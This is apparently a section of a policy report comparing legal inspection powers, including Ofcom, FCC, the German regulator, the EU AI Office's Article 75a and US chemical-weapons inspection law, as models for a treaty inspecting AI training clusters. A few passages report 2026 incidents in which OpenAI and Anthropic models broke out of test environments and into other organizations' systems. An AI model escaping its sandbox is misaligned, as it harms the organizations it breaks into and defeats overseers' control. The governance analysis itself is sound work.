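A section 97 warrant lets officials both arrive without warning and test a system, which Ofcom cannot clearly do together under Schedule 12 to the Online Safety Act. It cannot be used for routine visits, because it requires suspicion of a crime, but it would be a better model for undeclared sites. If a country made it a crime to run an undeclared cluster, a similar warrant would let inspectors enter and test the machines. Hidden clusters would be harder to find than illegal transmitters, though, because officials can trace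 a transmitter by its signal, while a cluster might show up only in its use of electricity and cooling.

### Radio stations in the United States

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcasting and most other uses of radio in the United States. Section 303(n) of title 47 of the US Code (*Powers and duties of Commission*) lets it inspect the equipment of radio stations that need a license, to check that they follow the rules. The FCC says that it needs a search warrant only in criminal matters, and that it may also inspect radio equipment whose owner has no license.

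The FCC requires broadcasters to admit its inspectors during business hours or whenever the station is on the air. Because data centers run day and night, the same rule would let inspectors enter them at any hour. FCC inspectors may also order special equipment tests and require a station to operate during the day with its nighttime equipment settings. The equivalent for AI would be to make an operator run a workload that inspectors choose, which is much harder to prepare for than a demonstration the company has designed.

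Broadcasters must also produce certain records on request, including measurements of how their equipment performs. The FCC (1982) requires operators of relays and other auxiliary broadcast services to hand over any logs they must keep under its rules. A similar FCC rule covers personal radio services, such as citizens band radio.

A licensee that refuses an inspection risks a fine and, in a serious case, the loss of its license. A commercial station cannot lawfully broadcast without a license, so it has little reason to turn an inspector away over a minor fault.

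A license makes inspection easier to justify because the station's owner asked to use a public resource and knew the conditions when applying. An owner who never asked the government for anything has a stronger claim to object to inspection. US courts also allow some warrantless inspections in closely regulated industries, as an exception to the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches.

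The FCC's power does not cover a data center that has no radio license. FCC inspectors might be able to check whether a wireless router there causes interference, but they could not count AI chips, read job logs or test a model. If a phone company with a radio license rented space to an AI lab, the license would not allow the FCC to inspect the lab's servers.

### Writing consent into a license

British licenses make the owner's agreement explicit. Condition 5 of Ofcom's *Wireless Telegraphy General Licence Conditions Booklet* requires licensees to give anyone Ofcom authorizes access to their radio equipment. A recent sample license from Ofcom for mobile spectrum contains the same duty. Under the Broadcasting Act 1990, *Part III Independent Radio Services*, a commercial radio station's license may require the holder to let Ofcom's staff, or others it authorizes, enter the premises and "inspect,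 examine, operate or test" the broadcasting equipment. A treaty law could use those four verbs almost unchanged.

Parliament has not always let the government demand such consent. The *Wireless Telegraphy Act 1949* barred licenses for receive-only equipment, such as household radios, from including a right to enter a private home. An AI law could similarly distinguish people who use models from companies that train them.

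The obvious objection is that most large data centers and AI labs don't need a license for what they do, so there is nothing to attach the condition to. A government could create one, however. It could require a permit for any cluster above the treaty's size threshold, on condition that the operator:

- admits the national authority and the treaty inspectors who accompany it
- keeps chip inventories and job logs
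- lets inspectors install cameras, seals and sensors
- runs tests that the inspectors choose

These conditions would fill several gaps in the data protection and online safety laws. The operator would have to keep the records that inspectors need, and monitoring could continue between visits. If the operator needed the permit before it started building, inspectors could also visit during construction. A lab that rents its computing would need its own permit, since the company it rents from cannot consent to interviews with the lab's researchers or to tests of its models.

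Officials would have to license many small operators at the draft treaty's threshold, and far fewer at the one Baker and colleagues propose.

A permit system has weaknesses at any threshold. An operator hiding a cluster will not apply for a permit, so the law would still have to provide for warrants to search undeclared sites. Regulators may also hesitate to revoke a permit if hospitals or banks rely on the same data center. A better penalty would be to switch off only the chips that inspectors could not check, much as the draft treaty proposes.

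Companies could also argue that their consent was not free, especially if they had built their data centers before the permit existed. The government would have to answer that large training runs are dangerous enough to need permission, as nuclear power is, because it could not claim, as it can with radio, that the companies were using a scarce public resource. In Europe, a judge might treat the consent as a formality, so the law should also limit officials' discretion and give companies access to a court, as the European Court of Human Rights required in *Italgomme*.

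Inspection doesn't require a license, though. British companies have not needed an individual license to run a telecoms network since 2003 (they do need one to use most radio spectrum), but Parliament still gave Ofcom the power to inspect their networks. A permit would mainly add continuing duties and the threat of losing permission to operate.

### Telecoms regulators and the AI Act

Some telecoms regulators in the EU can already enter AI companies' premises under powers that don't depend on a license. Countries that chose these regulators as market surveillance authorities under the AI Act had to give them the inspection powers set out in EU product law.

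Germany chose the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms, energy, post and rail networks, to supervise AI in radio equipment and in sensitive areas such as education, critical infrastructure and the management of workers. It took up this role on 29 July 2026, according to Bundesnetzagentur (2026). Other regulators supervise AI in the sectors they already regulate, including the financial regulator BaFin in banking.

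Germany's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) gives the Bundesnetzagentur the EU powers to inspect without warning and to enter premises that a company uses for its business. Officials may enter only during normal business hours, unless they need to prevent an urgent danger to public safety. They may bring in outsiders to help with technical work.

They may also inspect a product remotely through an application programming interface, which lets one program send queries to another. With suitable access, officials could query a model themselves. Under Ofcom's remote viewing power, by contrast, the company's employees operate the system while officials watch.

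Other parts of the German law are weaker. One provision sets a maximum fine of €50,000 for refusing to hand over the logs of a high-risk AI system, which is very small for a leading AI company. Objections and lawsuits do not suspend BaFin's orders, but the law contains no such general rule for the Bundesnetzagentur, so a company could presumably delay the agency's orders by objecting, unless the agency ordered immediate enforcement.

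A treaty law could also adapt the rules on how BaFin shares confidential findings with foreign bodies. BaFin may share them only if the foreign body's staff have a comparable duty of secrecy, and it must tell the staff to use the findings only for the purpose for which it sent them.

Slovenia also chose its communications regulator, AKOS. The same EU regulation requires Slovenia to give its market surveillance authorities the power to inspect without warning and to enter business premises. Each country can decide whether officials must first apply to a court.

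These regulators have had little reason to use their powers so far. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains that a July 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Bans on certain uses of AI already apply. The amendment added two more, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

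Many governments were also slow to set up their authorities. Only eight of the 27 member states had notified the European Commission of their single point of contact by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The deadline was August 2025, and Germany missed it by almost a year.

The Bundesnetzagentur will both help AI companies and inspect them, and these two jobs may conflict. Its president, Klaus Müller, describes it as an "enabler" for the AI industry, and it is setting up a program to help small companies develop and test AI systems. Staff who help companies may be reluctant to inspect them unannounced.

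The two regulators' tasks also differ from those a treaty would involve. Market surveillance authorities check products that companies sell or put to use, so a training run for an unreleased model would normally be outside their work. They also do not generally supervise a chatbot whose developer built the underlying model, because the July amendment leaves most such systems to the AI Office in Brussels.

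## The EU AI Office: inspectors from a supranational body

The AI Office is the closest existing thing to an international AI inspectorate. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and its officials may enter a company's premises in any of the 27 member states without the national government's consent. This power comes from Article 75a of the AI Act, which was added by a July 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and has applied since 2 August 2026.

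### Which AI the officials can inspect

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose model is a trained network that can perform many different tasks. A system is what a company builds on it, such as a chatbot with its interface and filters. Article 75a covers no models and only two groups of systems. The definitions are in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the text of the July amendment.

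The AI Office supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both. ChatGPT qualifies because it runs on OpenAI's own models. If another firm builds a tutoring app on an OpenAI model, national authorities supervise the app. They also keep four kinds of system even where one company made everything:

- AI related to products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices
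- AI for critical infrastructure
- certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide
- AI for the administration of justice

The AI Office also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, a status the Commission gives to services that more than 45 million people in the EU use each month. X has this status, so the Grok chatbot inside X is in scope. The separate Grok app is also in scope, because xAI built both the app and the model. Ofcom could not investigate that app over illegal images.

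National authorities still supervise businesses that merely use these systems, unless those businesses belong to the same group as the developer. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

This definition does not depend on computing power. A company that only rents out chips normally neither provides nor uses an AI system in the Act's sense, so the AI Office could not enter its data center under Article 75a. That would exclude many of the sites declared under a treaty.

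### How an inspection runs

Before an inspection, the AI Office must inform the market surveillance authority of the member state where the company or its legal representative is situated, but it does not need that authority's agreement. If a company has its European headquarters in Ireland, the AI Office must tell the Irish authority even when it inspects an office in Spain, where Spanish police may have to help. A treaty law would do better to require notice to the authority of the country where the building stands.

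The company need not receive any warning, since the EU product law on which the article builds provides for unannounced visits. When officials carry out the inspection, they must tell the company its subject and purpose, the possible fines and the right to challenge the decision in the EU's own court. They may then:

- enter any of the company's business premises, land or property in the Union
- examine books, data and other relevant material, whatever medium holds them
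- take copies or extracts
- ask the company's representatives and staff to explain facts or documents, and record the answers
- seal premises, books or records for as long as the inspection requires

Article 75a gives officials a broad power to copy "data" and, unlike the rules on ICO warrants, does not require copies to be legible. Officials could therefore probably copy model weights if these were relevant to the system under inspection, though the article does not mention weights or give them special protection.

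The AI Office's power to question staff is also stronger than the power under a British assessment notice, which provides for interviews only with willing people. The AI Office can impose daily penalties on a company to obtain correct and complete answers during an inspection. But the questions must concern the subject of the visit, so officials inspecting a chatbot's labels could not ask an engineer about unrelated training runs.

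Seals let officials close a server room overnight and continue the next morning. They must come off when the inspection ends, which rules out the long-term seals that the IAEA uses.

The list does not include running a test, but a separate paragraph lets the AI Office order a company to give access to its AI systems and explain them. Nothing appears to stop officials from serving this order as they arrive, which would let them run a live test without warning. Ofcom has no clear right to do this under the Online Safety Act. However, the article does not define "access", so a company might offer an ordinary user account when officials want the controls its own engineers use.

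The same paragraph lets the AI Office order a company to keep data and documents. It would make sense to send the order as soon as an incident becomes public, before anyone plans a visit. A treaty inspectorate would need the same power to preserve job logs.

### If the company refuses

AI Office officials cannot force entry. If someone obstructs them, the national authority must give them the help they need and, where appropriate, ask the police to assist.

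The company also risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Daily penalties can reach 5 percent of its average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion, that is about €5.5 million a day, which would add up to the maximum fine after 219 days of refusal (0.03 × 365 ÷ 0.05). A lab close to finishing a valuable but forbidden model might be willing to pay, so the police matter more than the fines.

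### Whether officials need to suspect anything

The AI Office needs reasonable grounds for suspicion to open a formal investigation, but it may use its powers before then, on its own initiative or after a complaint. The article allows "all necessary" inspections without mentioning suspicion, so on a plain reading the Office could inspect companies routinely.

A court might read the article more narrowly. The AI Office must comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the Michelin judgment shows that in competition cases the EU courts require the Commission to have serious evidence before it inspects. Under the article, a national judge deciding whether to authorize force is also expected to ask what grounds the AI Office has for suspecting a breach. An official on a routine visit would have no good answer unless the law accepted random selection as sufficient grounds.

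### What each court decides

National law determines whether officials need a judge's approval to enter. If they do, the AI Office must apply for it. The Office may also apply beforehand as a precaution, so that police can be ready when the officials arrive.

As in *Roquette Frères*, the national judge only checks, promptly, that the planned coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge cannot review whether the inspection is necessary or demand anything from the AI Office's file, but can ask for a detailed explanation of the suspicion, how serious the suspected breach is and how the company was involved.

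Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can decide whether the inspection decision is lawful. A company would have about two months to sue, starting in the Court's lower court, the General Court. Suing does not suspend the inspection, but the company can ask for an urgent order to stop it.

If a lab believes that the AI Act does not cover a system AI Office officials want to see, it cannot use that argument to persuade the national judge to keep them out, because the question is one of legality. It normally has to admit them and argue the point before the Court in Luxembourg. This helps inspectors because 27 national judiciaries cannot each develop their own view of what the Act covers.

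The disadvantage for the company is delay. The General Court ruled on the Michelin inspection about a year and a half after it took place. If the Court annuls an inspection decision, the Commission can no longer use the evidence against the company, but the annulment would not undo a leak of a lab's model weights.

### A procedure written for cartels

Nearly all of this comes from competition law. Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003, which governs the Commission's antitrust inspections, lists the same five powers in very similar words: entry, examination, copying, sealing and questioning. It likewise requires member states to provide police help and places the same limits on the national judge. The Digital Services Act of 2022, the EU's law on online platforms, adapted the procedure and added orders for access to algorithms and for keeping documents. Article 75a adopts both.

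This history helps explain why the on-site powers do not include testing. Competition inspectors mostly look for emails, contracts and minutes that show what managers agreed, and they rarely need to run a system. AI inspectors often do, so a treaty law based on the five powers would need the same additions as one based on Ofcom's right to view.

The AI Act's inspection powers are narrower in one respect than the competition powers they are modelled on. With a judge's approval, competition officials can search the homes of directors and staff, but Article 75a of the AI Act mentions only business premises, land and property. It would not cover training records that a researcher kept on a laptop at home.

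Companies can also end a case by offering commitments, which the AI Office may make binding, and this too follows competition practice. Commitments suit a dispute over labels on AI-made images, but a treaty partner would be less satisfied if an inspectorate settled a case about an undeclared training run before anyone had established how large the run was.

### The models themselves: documents and remote access

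The duties that matter most to a treaty concern models, which Article 75a does not cover. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the separate powers that apply to models. Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand technical documentation and other information from the developer. If that information is not enough, or if the AI Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. The Office can request access to the model through an application programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

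If the model breaks the rules or poses a serious systemic risk, the AI Office can then require the developer to change it or withdraw it from the EU market. The maximum fine is again 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

| | AI systems in scope | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 75a | Articles 91 and 92 |
| Main duties in force in late 2026 | Telling users that they are dealing with AI, marking AI-made content, obeying bans on certain uses | Documentation and copyright, plus systemic risk for the most advanced models |
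| Documents on demand? | Yes | Yes |
| Access to the working system or model? | Yes | Yes, through technical means |
| Entry to premises? | Yes, within the Union | Not mentioned |
| Order to keep records? | Yes | Not mentioned |

Articles 91 and 92 do not provide for entry. Article 75a applies when the AI Office performs its tasks under Article 75(1), which concern AI systems. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council text, which explain its purpose, also treat the Commission's authority over models as a separate matter. On the most natural reading, officials cannot enter a lab to check whether it has assessed the risk that its model could help someone build a weapon.

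There is a limited way around this. An inspection of ChatGPT, for example, may turn up documents about the model underneath. The AI Office may use information from an inspection only for the purposes of the AI Act, but the rules on models are part of that Act, so it could apparently use those documents. After *Deutsche Bahn*, though, it could not safely send officials in to look for them.

Some inspections of systems could legitimately extend to how a model was trained. The new ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, for example, depends partly on whether the developer has reasonable safeguards, and the recitals list data cleaning and training a model to refuse requests among these. Officials checking those safeguards would have good reason to look at training data and training records, though the amount of computation in a training run would still be irrelevant to that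 inspection.

### Models that never leave the company

A lab's most capable model may be one that no customer can use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. A company may also use a model for its own research and never release it. Whether the AI Act covers such models is disputed.

Pistillo, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, finds support in the Act's definitions for covering AI systems that companies use internally. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use, including for its "own use in the Union". If a lab's staff in Paris use an internal AI system to write software, the lab has arguably put it into service there. The argument is weaker for a system that only staff in California use.

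Two exemptions support the opposite reading. The Act does not apply to AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, or to research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. Pistillo reconciles the provisions by reading the Act to cover general internal use, but not purely scientific research or testing before internal use.

The law firm Weil is more cautious and advises that the Act generally does not cover a general-purpose model used only internally. This exclusion applies only if the company could offer its products and services without the model, and if its use of the model leaves people's rights untouched. A model that writes much of the code for a lab's next commercial product might well fail the first condition.

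The argument became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, according to which an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. The paper concludes that companies cannot assume the models they keep in-house fall outside the Act. The warning is fair, but it does not settle whether the AI Office has a right to inspect those models.

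A treaty on dangerous training would have to state that its duties begin with the training run, whatever the company plans to do with the model afterward.

### Labs and servers outside the Union

Officials may enter premises only in the Union, and most leading labs train their models elsewhere. Mistral, which is based in Paris, is an exception. The AI Office could enter an American lab's premises only in Europe, where it would find as little as Irish data protection officers would in Dublin.

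Article 75a covers data on any medium but does not mention where the data is stored. It is therefore unclear whether officials inspecting that office could demand files stored in the United States that a computer in the office can open. The ICO and Ofcom can demand such files with a warrant.

The AI Office has more influence from a distance, because its powers over models apply to any company that offers one in the EU, wherever it is based. In The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the lawyer Elisabetta Righini of Sidley Austin explains that a company can be fined just for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation. It could also lose access to the European market.

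Remote access has the same weakness as Ofcom's remote viewing, because an evaluator cannot easily tell which model is answering. Officials who entered the premises could check the weights file on the machine, but the machine is probably in the United States.

Before it had these powers, the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months, and the company did not agree to share it until June 2026. The AI Office could now back a similar request with fines, though at some political risk. According to The Next Web, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under another law. Inspectors working under a treaty would at least have the consent of the government of the country where the servers are located.

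### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The July amendment requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources but sets no figure. The office can also draw on the scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Even so, a team of this size could not both evaluate models and visit declared sites across a continent.

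The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and may use its formal powers when these are not sufficient, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that some developers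 received no request because the Commission had recently been in close dialogue with them.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", a term from competition law. Under that law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but must not give a misleading answer. Article 75a draws the same distinction for AI systems. If the distinction also applies to these letters, which concern models, the AI Office began with the mildest form of request available, despite Righini's general warning about refusals.

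The Commission put more pointed questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. At the end of July, days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during testing. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. By 9 October it had demanded information from them, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

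Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented these demands as the first test of how far the rules reach. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, the AI Office sent the demands because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

The requests had not led to a formal case by early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission might open proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers had questioned in October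 whether the Act applied, since both incidents happened in tests.

The spokesperson's words imply that officials had not inspected either company on site. The AI Office does not appear to have inspected any other company either, though this is harder to establish because the Office does not have to announce inspections, although it must publish its decisions on commitments and breaches.

The two incidents also show that Article 75a would have helped little. The main rules at stake concern models, for which the AI Office has no express power of entry. The OpenAI model with the largest role was for internal research, which the Act may exempt. The most useful evidence was probably on servers outside the Union. Four months after the disclosures, officials were still reading the material the companies had sent.

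### How far a treaty could follow the EU

The arrangement resembles a treaty inspectorate in several ways. Officials answer to a body above the member states and work on those states' territory. They inform local authorities beforehand, and those authorities must help them. The AI Office can also ask a national authority to inspect on its behalf under national law. A treaty inspectorate with the same power could use local staff who know the language and the courts.

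A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the AI Office to look into it, which is a weak equivalent of a challenge inspection. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request but can decline if it gives reasons. It has up to four months to reply, whereas the draft treaty allows 24 hours for opening a suspected site.

The legal foundation, however, is different. An EU regulation is directly applicable, so it becomes law in every member state without a vote in national parliaments, and companies and officials can rely on it in national courts. If a government refused to send police, the Commission could take that government to the EU Court, which can also annul an unlawful inspection.

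An AI treaty would have none of this by default, so each country would have to write the inspectors' powers, the police's duty to help and the limits on the judge into its own statutes. A country could later repeal those provisions, and nobody could compel it to keep them. The treaty would also need its own tribunal to take the EU Court's place. The United States and China have never given a foreign court that kind of authority over inspections of their companies.

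The EU could itself join the treaty and set out the inspection powers in one regulation for all 27 member states. It has done something similar with nuclear material, where inspectors from Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, work alongside those of the IAEA. AI Office officials could similarly accompany treaty inspectors.

Article 75a would need changes first. The AI Office may appoint outside experts, and the article has no nationality rule for them, but it gives the on-site powers only to the Office's own officials. It also limits the use of information from inspections to the purposes of the AI Act. Even the Commission staff who enforce the Digital Services Act may use this information in their own cases only if the company agrees. A foreign government would have no right to it without a new legal provision allowing disclosure.

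## Chemical weapons inspections: how US and UK law admits foreign inspectors

A treaty outside the EU's legal system can still get foreign inspectors into private buildings if each country passes a law to admit them. The United States and Britain passed such laws for the Chemical Weapons Convention, a worldwide ban that took effect in April 1997. Its inspectors work for the Technical Secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague. They visit ordinary factories as well as military sites, because some ingredients of chemical weapons are also used in pesticides and ink. AI chips pose a similar problem, because they can be used to answer customers' questions or to carry out a forbidden training run.

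Britain passed its law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1996. Congress did not pass one until October 1998, almost 18 months after the treaty took effect. American critics objected mainly that the inspections would violate the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures. A US law on AI inspections would face the same objection.

### When American inspectors need a warrant

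The basic rule dates from *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). A San Francisco tenant refused to admit a housing inspector who had no warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The Supreme Court sided with the tenant, but it allowed judges to issue warrants without suspicion of a violation in the particular home, as long as the inspection followed reasonable standards, such as the time since the last visit or the type of building. This was the origin of the administrative warrant. In *See v. City of Seattle*, decided alongside *Camara*, the Court applied the same rule to a locked commercial warehouse.

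In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the government sought an exception to the warrant rule after a plumbing and electrical business turned away a workplace safety inspector. It argued that employers would hide violations while inspectors obtained a warrant. The Court answered that a judge can issue a warrant without telling the owner, and that most businesses would consent to inspection without one. A warrant would also assure the owner that the inspection followed a plan with "specific neutral criteria".

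### The exception for closely regulated industries

The Supreme Court has allowed inspections without a warrant in a few industries, including liquor, firearms and mining. It set out the current test in *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a junkyard where police found stolen cars. The industry must first be closely regulated. The inspections must then meet three conditions:

1. A substantial government interest lies behind the regulation.
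2. The regulation would not work properly if inspectors needed warrants.
3. The law is an adequate substitute for a warrant, because it tells owners to expect inspections and limits their time, place and scope.

The Court narrowed this exception in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles had required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. The Court decided that hotels were not closely regulated, since many other businesses also need licenses and must follow hygiene rules. It added that the industries it had accepted earlier all posed a clear risk to the public, while hotels did not. Hotel owners therefore had to have a chance to get a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before they could be penalized for refusing it.

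Lower courts have since had to work out what still qualifies. Hartz (2024), in *Johnson v. Smith*, considered a Kansas man who trains bird dogs at his home. State inspectors could arrive there unannounced, and charged $200 if nobody let them in within 30 minutes. The federal appeals court in Denver did not decide whether the inspections were lawful. It sent the case back for the trial court to find out whether dog training is closely regulated, by looking at four things:

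- the history of warrantless inspections in the industry
- how extensive and intrusive the regulation is
- whether other jurisdictions regulate the industry in a similar way
- whether the industry would threaten public welfare if nobody regulated it

### AI labs and data centers under the test

The first two factors would favor AI companies. US officials have no tradition of inspecting data centers without warrants, and most of the rules that apply to the buildings, such as fire codes, also apply to warehouses and offices. The third factor would help the government only a little. In *Burger* the Court counted 38 similar laws in other US states, and American judges might give European AI law much less weight.

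The fourth factor gives the government its best argument. Hartz points out that a new industry can count as closely regulated without any history if it presents a substantial new threat, and gives nuclear power as the example. A lab training models above the draft AI treaty's thresholds would fit that reasoning better than a university department with three servers. But appeals courts disagree about how much danger matters, and most that have considered the question treat it as one factor among several.

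Congress could not solve the problem just by ordering inspections. In *Patel* the Court declined to count the inspection rule itself as evidence of close regulation, because any inspection law would then justify itself. Congress would first have to regulate what the companies do, for example by requiring detailed job logs, approval of training runs and permits for large clusters. That is another reason to consider the permit system modelled on radio licenses.

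Even then, the government would have to show that requiring a warrant would hinder inspections. The Court has distinguished defects in a building, which are hard to conceal quickly, from guns in a dealer's storeroom, which are easy to move. Racks of chips are hard to hide quickly, like the building defects, but job logs are easy to move, like the guns. Still, a judge can issue a warrant in secret, and officers can guard records while a court considers an objection. The Court ruled against the government for these reasons in both *Barlow's* and *Patel*.

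Random selection suits an administrative warrant but can make a warrantless inspection harder to justify. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court warned against warrantless inspections so "random, infrequent, or unpredictable" that owners do not expect them. The Court upheld the mining law because it required at least four inspections a year of underground mines and two of surface mines. A treaty law could do the same by requiring a minimum number of visits to each declared site and choosing only the dates at random.

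An AI inspection law would be much safer legally if it required a warrant whenever a company refused entry. The government would lose little, because judges do not require suspicion of a violation to issue an administrative warrant. Even if the law required no warrant, the government might need a court's help to enter. In an early liquor case, the Supreme Court accepted that agents needed no warrant but ruled that they should not have broken a lock, because Congress had only made refusal an offense and had not authorized force.

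### Monitoring devices and the lobster boats

Warrants are harder to apply to the cameras and sensors that an AI treaty would leave in place between visits. In the closest recent case, a lobsterman challenged a Maine rule that requires boats with federal lobster permits to carry a GPS tracker. The tracker records its position once a minute whenever the boat is in the water, even when the boat is docked or on a family trip. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the rule in November 2025 in *Thompson v. Wilson* (Thompson, 2025).

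Judge Thompson's reading of *Burger* would help an inspectorate, because it requires the government to show that it needs to search without a warrant, but not that it chose the least intrusive method. A tracker also leaves officials no discretion about whom to search, because it tracks every boat in the same way. She admitted that a continuous search tests the limits of the *Burger* rules on time, but thought this one acceptable because it was minimally intrusive.

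The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 5 October 2026 (ABC News, *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman*, 2026). The refusal leaves the rule in force for about 1,200 lobster fishermen, but it does not mean the Court agrees with the appeals court's decision, which other appeals courts need not follow. The decision also rests on a concession no AI company would make, that its industry is closely regulated. The lobstermen accepted this in the trial court, and the appeals court would not let them take it back.

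In 2023, by contrast, the Fifth Circuit appeals court set aside a federal rule requiring GPS trackers on charter fishing boats in the Gulf of Mexico. It doubted that the exception for closely regulated industries applied to those boats. The court's territory includes Texas, where companies have built some of the largest AI data centers.

Milito, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Brief of the Cato Institute and National Federation of Independent Business*, raised two further objections that would apply to sensors in a server room. They argued that a compulsory tracker is a seizure as well as a search, because the government takes over part of the owner's property. They also pointed out that even a judge could not have authorized such long tracking, since warrants for tracking devices last at most 45 days under federal rules and 60 under Maine's. The Supreme Court's refusal leaves both arguments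 undecided. If courts accepted the second, an inspectorate might have to keep renewing its authority for each site.

The type of device would matter too. A GPS tracker reports only where a boat is, and a meter that reports a building's total power use collects about as little. A camera in the server room, or a tap on the data passing between chips, would record far more, which would weaken the argument that the search is minimally intrusive.

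### Consent first, then a warrant

The 1998 chemical weapons law mostly avoids these disputes because it provides for a judge's warrant whenever the owner refuses to let inspectors in, instead of relying on the exception for closely regulated industries.

The Technical Secretariat first notifies the US national authority of an inspection. Under section 6724 of title 22 of the U.S. Code, the authority must pass written notice of a routine inspection to the site's owner and operator within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. The notice gives the type of inspection, the reason for choosing the site, the start time and the inspectors' names.

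The government must then ask for consent. Section 6725 of the U.S. Code lets the owner or operator refuse "for any reason or no reason". After a refusal, the government can apply for a warrant, and the judge normally hears the application without the owner present.

For a routine inspection, the government needs only an administrative warrant. The judge must promptly issue it if the government submits an affidavit, or sworn statement, that covers eight points. An AI law could adapt all eight, including those that depend on which chemicals are at the site. The treaty sorts these chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and other chemicals with few peaceful uses, while Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk.

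| What the affidavit must show | A possible version for AI |
|---|---|
| The treaty is in force for the United States | The AI treaty is in force |
| The site has to report data and is subject to routine inspection | The site holds a cluster above the treaty's size threshold |
| The purpose is one the law allows, such as checking the site's declarations | Checking the chip inventory and job logs |
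| The items, documents and areas to be searched and seized | Racks, serial numbers and logs, with a clear rule on model weights |
| The site has had no more than one routine inspection that year (except at Schedule 1 sites), and for Schedule 3 and similar sites the national total will not pass 20 | A maximum number of visits for each site |
| The treaty body followed its own selection rules, which for Schedule 3 sites means a weighted random draw | A random draw weighted by the size of the cluster |
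| The earliest start and latest finish | The same |
| The visit will not exceed the treaty's time limits unless the operator agrees | The same, with separate authority for cameras and sensors |

The judge does not have to decide whether the visit is necessary, so the hearing could be short. The warrant repeats the eight points and names the foreign inspectors and their American escorts, if the government knows who they will be. Owners therefore know who is coming and what those people may look at, which was one of the Supreme Court's main concerns in *Camara*.

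Once the government has a warrant, anyone who willfully refuses entry or delays the inspection breaks the law. As enacted, the penalty was up to $25,000 for each day of refusal, and a knowing refusal could also bring a year in prison. Managers at a leading AI lab would take the prison term seriously, even though the fine would be negligible for the company.

### Who comes, and what they may see

An FBI special agent accompanies each inspection team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. Staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join. Congress presumably wanted to reassure companies that a treaty inspection would not lead to a pollution fine. A law on AI inspections could similarly exclude officials who enforce export controls, though the government might then miss violations.

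The US President can object to individual inspectors, and no court can review the objection. One ground for objecting is a risk to the country's "economic well-being". If an AI treaty gave the United States and China the same right, each could keep out any engineer from the other country who had worked at a competing lab. The two countries might then have trouble assembling a competent inspection team.

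Inspectors may not examine financial, pricing, personnel, patent or research data unless the treaty requires it. At an AI lab, research data would arguably include the training code and experimental results, which inspectors most need to see. If an AI inspection law copied this clause, inspectors could see that material only if the AI treaty expressly required it. The clause also exempts staff and their personal cars from inspection as they leave the site. A drive holding a model's weights fits in a pocket, so the draft AI treaty's power to search people leaving a suspected site matters at a lab.

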